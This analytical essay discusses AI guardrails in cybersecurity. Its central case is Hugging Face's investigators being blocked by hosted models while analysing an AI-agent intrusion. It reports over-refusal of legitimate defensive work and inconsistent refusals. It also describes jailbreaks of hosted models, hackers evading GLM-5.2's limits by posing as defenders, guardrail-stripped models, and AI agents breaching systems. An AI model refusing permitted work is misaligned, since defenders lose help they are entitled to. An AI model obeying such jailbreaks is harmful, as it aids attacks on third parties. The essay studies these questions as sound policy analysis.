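OpenAI had reduced the guardrails on the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but full guardrails hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The investigators wanted AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. When they sent the material to leading commercial models, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the material was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

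Hugging Face wrote that its agents did in hours what would usually take days, and that the attack data and stolen credentials never left its systems. It advised other defenders to have their own model vetted and ready before an incident. It also said that the lockout was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Other accounts go further than Hugging Face's own disclosure. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese model. The disclosure credits the detection to an AI-assisted monitoring system without naming the model, and mentions GLM-5.2 only for analysing the log. The lockout delayed the investigators at a bad moment, but nothing in the disclosure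 suggests that it let the agents do more damage.

### One request, two purposes

A working exploit lets a tester prove that a flaw is real and check that a patch closes it, but it also lets a criminal break in. Even requests that sound criminal can have a lawful use. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes an example request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. A thief could use the tool to take over accounts, but a red team could use it, with the owner's consent, to find out whether a thief would succeed.

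The owner's consent separates a legitimate test from a crime, but a model cannot confirm consent from the text of a request, because a criminal can paste in a forged contract. Soni and Singh report that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating their activity as legitimate defence, which made AI companies wary of loosening safeguards. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), some hackers got past GLM-5.2's limits simply by claiming to be protecting their own company.

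Some requests are more useful to attackers than others. An exploit for an unpatched flaw may be as useful to a criminal as to a defender. A log of a past attack mostly contains what the attacker already knows, though he might ask which of his actions looked suspicious. A provider could therefore have allowed Hugging Face's request at fairly low risk if its filter had been able to distinguish it from a request to plan an attack. Making that distinction requires precise safeguards, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* concedes that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release its strongest hacking models widely.

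The best argument for refusing anyway is that AI gives the ability to attack to people who have no relevant training and belong to no profession. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) points out that any doctor knows how to poison someone, but murderous doctors are rare because their long training also instils a moral code. If this is right, refusals matter most against novices, who need the help and are probably the worst at getting around a guardrail.

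### What a stricter filter costs

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a provider receives a million security-related requests a day, 1% of them malicious, and can choose between two filters.

| Illustrative result per day | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked, out of 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Malicious requests missed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Honest requests blocked, out of 990,000 | 49,500 (5%) | 198,000 (20%) |

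About 85% of the requests that the looser filter blocks are honest. It blocks 90% of malicious requests and only 5% of honest ones, but honest requests are far more common.

The stricter filter stops another 900 malicious requests and blocks another 148,500 honest ones. Let *q* be the malicious share of requests, *d* the extra share of malicious requests that the stricter filter blocks, and *f* the extra share of honest requests that it blocks. The number of additional honest refusals for each additional malicious request stopped is then

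(1 − *q*) · *f* / (*q* · *d*) = (0.99 × 0.15) / (0.01 × 0.09) = 165.

The stricter filter is worth having if an average missed request does more than 165 times as much harm as an average false refusal. That could easily be true if the missed request leads to ransomware in a hospital and the false refusal delays a student by five minutes. It is less likely if most malicious requests cause no harm and some of the refusals affect people during an emergency.

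The answer also depends heavily on *q*, the malicious share of requests. If *q* is 10%, the ratio falls from 165 to 15, and the case for strictness is much stronger. If vetting reduces *q* to one in 10,000, the ratio rises to about 16,700. Verified access applies this reasoning. The provider vets security workers and gives them a model with fewer refusals. Vetting makes a loose filter reasonable because it changes who sends the requests, even though the filter classifies them no more accurately.

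If three quarters of the blocked attackers get equally good help from an open-weight model, the stricter filter prevents only a quarter of the harm it appears to prevent, and the ratio needed to justify it rises from 165 to 660.

Providers face political pressure over what their models refuse. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak that got around Fable's guardrails on hacking. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about that model's guardrails. A month later David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, cited the Hugging Face lockout as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Providers still have good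 reason to err on the strict side, because they could lose a product over one jailbreak, while a false refusal only annoys some customers.

### Refusal for everyone

The simplest policy is to refuse dangerous requests whoever sends them. It protects possible victims from attackers who depend on a hosted model, and the provider doesn't have to judge anyone's identity. But it hurts defenders whose work looks like an attack. Antipov (2026), a Russian article discussed below, describes an employee at a smartphone component maker who found that the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task.

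The policy can also fail against persistent attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks that seek help with hacking, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%, a big improvement. But an attacker who tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because OpenAI also runs separate filters, looks for suspicious accounts, and trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk. A hosted provider can also ban someone who keeps trying, which may help more than any single refusal.

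Better training can reduce unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. That result covers many kinds of difficult requests, but on hacking specifically, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted and warned that they might interrupt legitimate defensive work.

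### Verified access

When OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, it explained that the programme checked applicants' identity and other signs of trustworthiness, then set its filters to block fewer requests. In August 2026 the company introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters around OpenAI's general-purpose models. Daybreak Red adds models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to be better at certain hacking tasks.

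Anthropic has a similar arrangement, the Cyber Verification Program. In October 2026 it expanded the programme to three tiers and merged Project Glasswing into it. Glasswing members move to the highest tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and the software that flies aircraft, and Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

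OpenAI and Anthropic have both measured how much advanced hacking work gets through at different levels. OpenAI's test includes chaining exploits and bypassing login checks. Anthropic's test uses 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark, according to The Hacker News.

| Model and access | Who can get it | Advanced work that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | General users | 1.5% |
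| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Vetted individuals and organisations | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Vetted individuals and organisations | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, ordinary | General users | 0 of 50 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Defense Access | Vetted individuals and organisations | 4 of 50 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Red Team Access | Vetted organisations only | 50 of 50 tasks |

The two tests use different tasks, so the companies' figures aren't comparable. But at each company, the lower tier allows hardly any of this work and the next tier allows nearly all of it. With Red Team Access, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

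These results don't show that the lower tiers are useless, because both tests concentrate on the work those tiers are meant to restrict and barely measure tasks such as reading logs or analysing malware. The wording of a request also seems to matter a great deal, so a refusal rate reflects the particular prompts used at least as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue refused or failed to complete 98% of OpenAI's advanced requests, yet it did best on the standard version of ExploitBench, which requires a full exploit from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

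Established organisations gain most from verified access. An in-house red team can qualify for Anthropic's second tier with evidence such as a recent security audit and testers who hold recognised certificates. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals, including freelancers who report flaws for rewards, can get only Defense Access. A new testing firm with no accreditation or record of published flaws has to wait until it has been registered for a year. Red Team Access covers at most 75 people per organisation, and Specialized Access at most 25. Security firms need separate approval to use the model for their customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

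OpenAI is more open. It accepts individuals for Daybreak Red, and it lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. A small company may therefore benefit without applying for access itself, by buying one of these products. OpenAI then has to rely on the firm selling the product to know its customers.

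Verified accounts are valuable to steal because a thief gets the owner's permissions. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September, and from 15 December Anthropic will require login methods that resist phishing even for its lowest tier. Anthropic generally keeps customers' data to check for misuse, which is sensible but makes the programme less attractive to anyone whose work is secret.

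### Refusals after vetting

Vetted researchers still complain about refusals. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, draws on a TechCrunch report from July 2026, before both companies reorganised their programmes. In his account, people in the industry said the same request could get a detailed answer one day, a shortened one another day and a refusal on a third. They also said they spent time rewording requests and proving their work was lawful instead of analysing code.

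OpenAI's figures support the complaint. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model the company built for vetted specialists, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in its test, and OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had met persistent refusals. The 95% for its successor suggests that the company fixed much of the problem, but that average doesn't measure whether the same request gets the same answer every day. Anthropic warns that people in its programme may still find allowed work blocked.

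Inconsistent refusals can be worse than predictable ones. A team can plan around a model that it knows won't write exploits, but if the model sometimes helps, the team may build its procedure on that help and then lose it. Some researchers told TechCrunch that filters hardly bothered them because they found the flaws themselves and used AI only for preparatory work, such as explaining unfamiliar code.

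### Whether Hugging Face could have enrolled earlier

One could reply that Hugging Face should have joined one of these programmes before it needed help. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said no leading provider offered a verified route for incident responders. As reported, this claim is too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes for vetted security workers by then. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after the break-in, which suggests that Hugging Face was not already a member.

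Kelley has a stronger case if she meant a route that works during an emergency. Even under the October rules, Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. The intrusion lasted about four days, according to a SANS Institute article by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident. If Hugging Face had applied when the intrusion began, it might have gained access about halfway through.

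It is less clear whether enrolment would have prevented the lockout. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Daybreak Blue fixes the problem Hugging Face's responders had. OpenAI lists incident response among Daybreak Blue's uses. But the published refusal test results don't show how any tier handles thousands of lines of real attack commands, and vetted researchers were complaining about the July programme.

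Lee doesn't think responders should depend on a provider's permission. In his SANS Institute article, he writes that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He made a similar point on a panel, summarised in SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, when he compared forensics with AI to riding an e-bike and forensics without it to riding an ordinary bicycle. AI cut the work of rebuilding timelines at Hugging Face from three or four days to about one, but investigators had used the underlying techniques for twenty years. His comparison makes the lockout look less alarming, although the extra days could matter a lot if the intruder were still inside.

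OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes vetting the data as well as the person. A company would give the provider verifiable evidence that a log came from its machines and that its security team was analysing it. The provider could then relax the relevant safeguards for that job only. This suits incident response better than general permission to hack. However, the company would probably have to set up the evidence system in advance, and an intruder who controlled its machines might be able to produce the same evidence.

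### Open weights

With an open-weight model, no provider can refuse halfway through an investigation. Users can also run it locally and keep their work private, which verified access to a hosted model doesn't allow. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the security company Crowdfense, told TechCrunch that his colleagues use hosted models mostly to work out how software functions, and prefer local ones for finding flaws and writing exploits. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so they don't want to send it to any provider, even one whose model never refused.

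Self-hosting mainly benefits organisations with enough hardware and expertise, such as Hugging Face, whose business is running AI models. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, it is unrealistic for most security teams to build and run models of this class themselves. A school district under attack is therefore more likely to need a hosted model that will help, or an outside firm with access to one.

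Days after the lockout became public, the AI industry began using it in a political argument. The US government was reportedly considering a ban on the best Chinese models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, argued against prohibiting open weights, and more than 270 companies had signed it by 3 August. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Three days after the letter, the NVIDIA-led Open Secure AI Alliance launched, promising to build open tools for defence and asking policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets.

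Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. Its members do have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on and Hugging Face distributes the models. Anthropic, which signed neither document, sells access to closed models, but OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though their best models are closed. These financial interests don't make either side's argument wrong.

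*When guardrails go wrong* argues that a closed model caused the attack, other closed models failed to help with the defence, and an open one did help. This is accurate, but the incident also supports the case against open-weight models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran with reduced refusals, and anyone could run an equally capable open-weight model the same way. OpenAI could shut down its research model afterwards, but the open letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

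Many people already remove the guardrails from AI models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the guardrails. The security company ThreatDown counted over 6,000. According to ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, the number of such models added per month rose from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026, and users downloaded these models 22 million times in 30 days.

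Those numbers show that guardrails on open weights are easy to remove, but they don't measure how many people use the modified models for attacks. One person or automated system can download a model many times, and some users probably want a model that will write violent fiction. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing guardrails, says it just turns a model into "an answering machine". But Stokel-Walker found several models that their publishers advertised for offensive hacking, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware.

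Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In October the company removed one model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but it left similar ones up and did not tell Stokel-Walker why. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out guardrails themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering everyone the finished product. His point fits the argument about novices, because removing the most blatant models would barely slow an expert but might stop someone who doesn't know how to make one.

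How much harm open models can do depends on how capable they are. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's later tests, the model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its guardrails removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate test. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent test would be more convincing, but the compliance result matches a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery can control whether it refuses. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host such models.

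The dispute is narrower than the letter against a ban suggests. Amodei said he had never advocated banning open weights and wouldn't support a ban. He wants the government to test every model above a certain level of capability before release, whether open or closed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Amodei also called for a crackdown on companies that train models on rivals' outputs on an industrial scale. The government's test would be harder for an open model to pass, because a fair test has to assume that someone will remove the model's guardrails, whereas a closed model can be tested with them on, since its provider controls them.

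The argument for releasing open weights is therefore strong for models at the level of today's open ones and weaker for more capable models. GLM-5.2 is already on many people's machines, so a ban would mainly take it away from defenders who obey the law. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can break into well-protected systems. As long as no open model can do the same, keeping the weights of such a model closed still keeps that ability from most attackers.

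### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Nobody has published good figures on how often each model refuses legitimate defensive work. Cisco Talos advises security teams to monitor their own refusal rates, and pooling results from many teams would be a start. A better test would take requests from records of past incidents, including Hugging Face's, and send them to every tier of every provider on several different days. If Defense Access and Daybreak Blue handled nearly all of them, that would suggest the companies have fixed the problem behind the July lockout. Frequent or erratic refusals would strengthen the case for making open models the default for incident response.

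Providers could also publish how many verified accounts they have approved and how many they later closed for misuse. In the worked example, a malicious share of one in 10,000 justified a very loose filter. If the real share among verified users is close to that, Anthropic could probably offer Red Team Access to individuals too. A few serious attacks from verified accounts would be evidence against doing so. Neither company's approval gives a researcher legal permission to test someone else's system.

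Attackers' behavior after a refusal is the hardest thing to measure. Researchers could follow a sample of banned users on criminal forums, or have novices attack a simulated network with different models and count how many give up when one refuses. Refusals by hosted models mainly inconvenience defenders if most attackers switch to an open model and succeed, but they protect potential victims if most novices give up.

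When investigators can identify the model attackers used, they could help by reporting it. Hosted models would be over-represented in these reports, because their providers keep logs and can recognise their own models' work. Someone who runs an uncensored model at home leaves no provider logs, and Hugging Face could not tell at first which model had attacked it. Simple counts would therefore make open models look safer than they are, unless investigators also reported how many cases they could not trace.

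## What counts as a vulnerability, and who should be told

A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, so people who disagree about refusals also disagree about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. In ordinary software, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the owner meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's files. A jailbreak fits this description because the developer meant the model to refuse. But the user may get only text that was already available in a library.

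### The bomb example

Critics of jailbreak research often use the example of asking a model how to build a bomb. According to Qi and colleagues, these critics argue that jailbroken models pose no practical danger because their answers are naive and impractical. A jailbreak adds nothing if a web search helps just as much.

Qi and colleagues accept part of this, and in 2024 described the harm from jailbroken models as moderate. But they still count breaking a guardrail as a security failure, so researchers can study how to attack and defend guardrails without first deciding how dangerous each answer is.

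Cryptographers call a cipher broken once someone finds an attack that takes fewer steps than trying every key, even if the attack is too slow to put anyone's messages at risk. With a good 128-bit cipher, an attacker can do no better than try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, which would take about eleven trillion years on a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would break the cipher in this sense, though the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. Cryptographers use this standard because attacks tend to improve, and the machine could finish an attack of 2⁸⁰ steps in two weeks.

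The comparison makes guardrails seem stronger than they are, though. People expect a good cipher to last for decades, so any weakness in it is news, but testers have found ways around the guardrails of nearly every model. Readers learn little from one more bypass unless the tester also reports how much work it took, how many kinds of request it unlocks, and how dangerous the answers are.

The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much can depend on what counts as a vulnerability and who is told about it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June without details of the security concern. The order barred all foreign nationals from access, including those employed by Anthropic, so the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

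Anthropic defended itself using its critics' own criteria. It had seen a demonstration in which the jailbroken model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

If Anthropic is right, that demonstration hardly helped attackers. But someone might have found something worse with the same technique, because a tester who only wants to prove that a bypass exists can stop at the first harmless success. To find out, someone would have had to try the jailbreak on much harder targets. Developers should use the likely harm to decide how quickly to respond to a flaw, but they should record it even when that harm is small.

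### What developers pay for

Bug bounties, standing offers to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, show what developers count as a vulnerability. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and harmful content, explaining that model safety problems are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly. In March 2026 it added a separate safety bounty, which pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if the attack works at least half the time. The safety bounty still excludes general jailbreaks, but OpenAI occasionally runs private contests for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon.

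Google drew a similar line in the AI rewards programme it launched in October 2025. It pays for attacks that make an AI product take harmful actions or leak a user's data, and asks people to report jailbreaks and offensive answers through the product's feedback button. Anthropic has been more willing to pay for jailbreaks. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal ones in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and in 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000.

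These rules mostly depend on whether there is a victim. A prompt injection harms a user who never agreed to it, while somebody who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a rude poem harms nobody. The exceptions for biological weapons fit the same principle, because the weapons would harm other people.

OpenAI's requirement that an attack work half the time is harder to justify. It helps staff reproduce reported attacks, but an injection that works one time in ten is still dangerous if the attacker can send 20 e-mails.

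Public identifiers follow a similar pattern. A CVE record describes a flaw in a product that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. In June 2025 Microsoft published one for EchoLeak, a prompt injection in its 365 Copilot assistant that could let an attacker leak company data by sending a single e-mail. A jailbreak that yields only forbidden text does not obviously affect any of the three, and seldom gets a CVE. The count of more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 therefore provides almost no information about jailbreaks.

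### Two kinds of red team

In cybersecurity, a red team attacks a whole organisation the way a real intruder would. Senior managers agree the scope in advance, including which networks and buildings the team may enter, and set a goal such as reaching the payroll database. The staff who watch for intruders usually don't know about the exercise. The team might send a fake invoice, follow an employee through a door or exploit a forgotten server. The team then reports how far it got and whether anyone noticed.

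In AI, red teaming often means trying to prompt a model into producing forbidden output. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had government bodies, private organisations and its own staff spend thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards. Such work can find gaps in a guardrail that a network intruder would never look for, but it doesn't test whether the company's staff would notice an attack or know how to respond.

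The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, the hacking conference in Las Vegas, where more than 2,200 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. Some of the strongest criticism came later from Sven Cattell, who founded the conference's AI Village. In the *Hackers' Almanack*, which DEF CON published with University of Chicago researchers after its 2024 meeting, he argued that public red teaming of a model cannot work while developers fail to document properly what the model is supposed to do. A penetration tester who reads another customer's files has clearly broken a rule, but someone who gets a strange answer from a chatbot may or may not have found a flaw. Cattell wanted the field to adopt something like the CVE system.

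*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy already tried at the 2024 conference, where 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's safety programme paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed more information about its purpose, abilities or hazards. This gave testers a standard to test against. Correcting the documentation also counted as an outcome, which is useful if nobody can correct the model.

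In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that exercises called red teaming differed in their purpose, what they tested, who took part and what decisions they informed. Without those details, a buyer learns very little from reading that a model "passed red teaming". The researchers also warned that presenting red teaming as a cure-all comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

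### Telling the maker first

Researchers who found a software flaw once had to choose between publishing it immediately, which helped attackers, and telling only the maker, who might ignore them. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker privately, the maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch, and both publish when the patch is ready. If the maker misses a deadline, commonly 90 days, the researcher may publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

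All this assumes that the maker can fix the flaw. If no fix is possible, the maker is punished for missing a deadline it could not meet, and attackers learn about a flaw that will remain. Developers can make a given jailbreak or prompt injection work less often, but they usually can't be sure they have removed it. When Fable 5 returned, its new filter blocked the reported jailbreak "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*), a rate that few software makers would accept as a fix.

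It can also be unclear which maker to tell, because a prompt injection that beats one developer's model often works on its rivals' models too. The researcher who finds it may have to warn a dozen competitors, any of which might leak it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws and a shared system for sending them to every developer affected. Even such a system wouldn't reach the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

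A warning can help even when no patch exists. A company that learns its assistant will obey hidden text in an e-mail can make the assistant ask for approval before it sends anything. The company needs to know what an attack can do, but rarely needs the wording that makes it work. Researchers can therefore describe the danger publicly early on and withhold the method, although outsiders then can't check the claim.

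In the Fable 5 case, the report went to the government. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the US Treasury Secretary. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. Anthropic had the new filter in place 19 days after the order, whatever Amazon had told it beforehand. A private report to Anthropic with a one-month deadline might have produced the same filter without the shutdown, though Anthropic would have had less reason to rush.

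### A flaw in mathematics

Coordinated disclosure is harder when the flaw is in the mathematics of an encryption method, because there is no single vendor to notify. Even products that use the method correctly have the flaw, and the remedy is to replace the method everywhere.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

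The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement names no algorithm. It also compares two government notices of 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive ...". The notices can both be true if the attacks still need too much computing power to carry out, as with the cipher that takes 40,000 years to break. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly reports that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

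The urgency depends on more than the date of the first practical attack, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until somebody can break it. Some secrets will leak if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

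Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, and an attack on their encryption will be practical in 12. If the hospital takes five years to switch to encryption that resists the attack, a record it sends just before the switch must stay secret until year 15, three years after the attack becomes practical. If it switches within a year, its last vulnerable records need to stay secret only until year 11, so they are safe. A late switch can't protect messages someone has already copied, whereas a late patch for an ordinary flaw still keeps out future intruders.

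Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. That schedule is more informative than the reassurance in their statement. Other organisations have to choose *y* without knowing which algorithm to replace first or how much the discoveries have shortened *z*. They can still follow the NSA's advice and replace all the older public-key methods, but a company with a small budget would like to know where to start.

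### Whether to pause the research

The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the labs to pause, but says it is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement announced no pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The exact request is therefore still in doubt.

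The case for a pause rests largely on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and build on it. A mathematical method, like any idea, is harder to guard than a model's weights. On this view, each new secret result is another thing to guard, so the safest course is not to produce more yet.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, rejected this reasoning a day before the joint statement. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), supports caution about disclosing a discovery when people need time to assess the threat and protect deployed systems, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop an adversary from making them independently.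 She also attributes the strength of modern cryptography to decades of open research in which experts tried to break one another's designs. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

The disagreement depends partly on whether an adversary is more likely to discover the weaknesses independently or to steal the findings. If Chinese laboratories would discover them within a year, a pause in America would deprive defenders of a warning and achieve little. Theft is the greater danger if those laboratories are five years behind. Outsiders can't estimate well how likely either is while the methods and discovery dates are secret.

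A pause would also stop work on the replacements. Organisations are about to spend heavily on post-quantum methods, and it would be far better to find flaws in those before the switch than after it. Anthropic has already shown that AI can help find them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish them without helping attackers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in comments that Willison (2026) quotes, thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, provided it doesn't break all the hard problems that cryptography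 relies on.

Goldwasser also discusses a later set of Anthropic papers, published on 30 November, on the lattice mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. The quantum attack they describe would need resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems. Other experts can check these papers, but not the secret December findings, which are unrelated.

It seems sensible to withhold working attacks on encryption in current use and to keep testing the methods that will replace it. A short pause on attacking current encryption would be easier to justify than a general pause, because the public has already been warned and further attacks would add less to that warning. Another question is who should be told first. The NSA protects American secrets but also intercepts foreign communications, so it could have its own reasons to keep a weakness quiet. Its public call for an immediate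 switch suggests that it put defence first this time. But hospitals and banks in other countries use the same encryption, and the joint statement doesn't indicate that their governments received the details.

### Cathedral and the limits of permission

Outside testers also need to know what they may attack. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. The company sells AI security tools to the government and to businesses, so breaching a well-known company was good publicity.

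*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders test its systems and report what they find, though some coverage made it sound like an uninvited break-in. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules, not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, and exaggerating the importance of its findings for national security, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice.

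Anthropic's spokesperson told the *Post* that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. The agents reached some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, AI source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

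The way Cathedral got in makes the question of permission harder. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to commercial software that Anthropic used for jobs such as sales and administration. Anthropic can invite people to test systems it owns, but it can't give permission on behalf of a supplier whose software also serves other customers. A tester might reasonably target the supplier's software because a real intruder would, but a supplier that never agreed to a test might see it as a crime.

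Testers also have to decide how much they should read after getting into a system. Opening one harmless file can prove that a vulnerability exists, while reading salary records and private messages gives a better idea of the damage an attacker could do. Neither company has published a full log of what the agents opened, so outsiders can't tell whether Cathedral opened more than it needed to.

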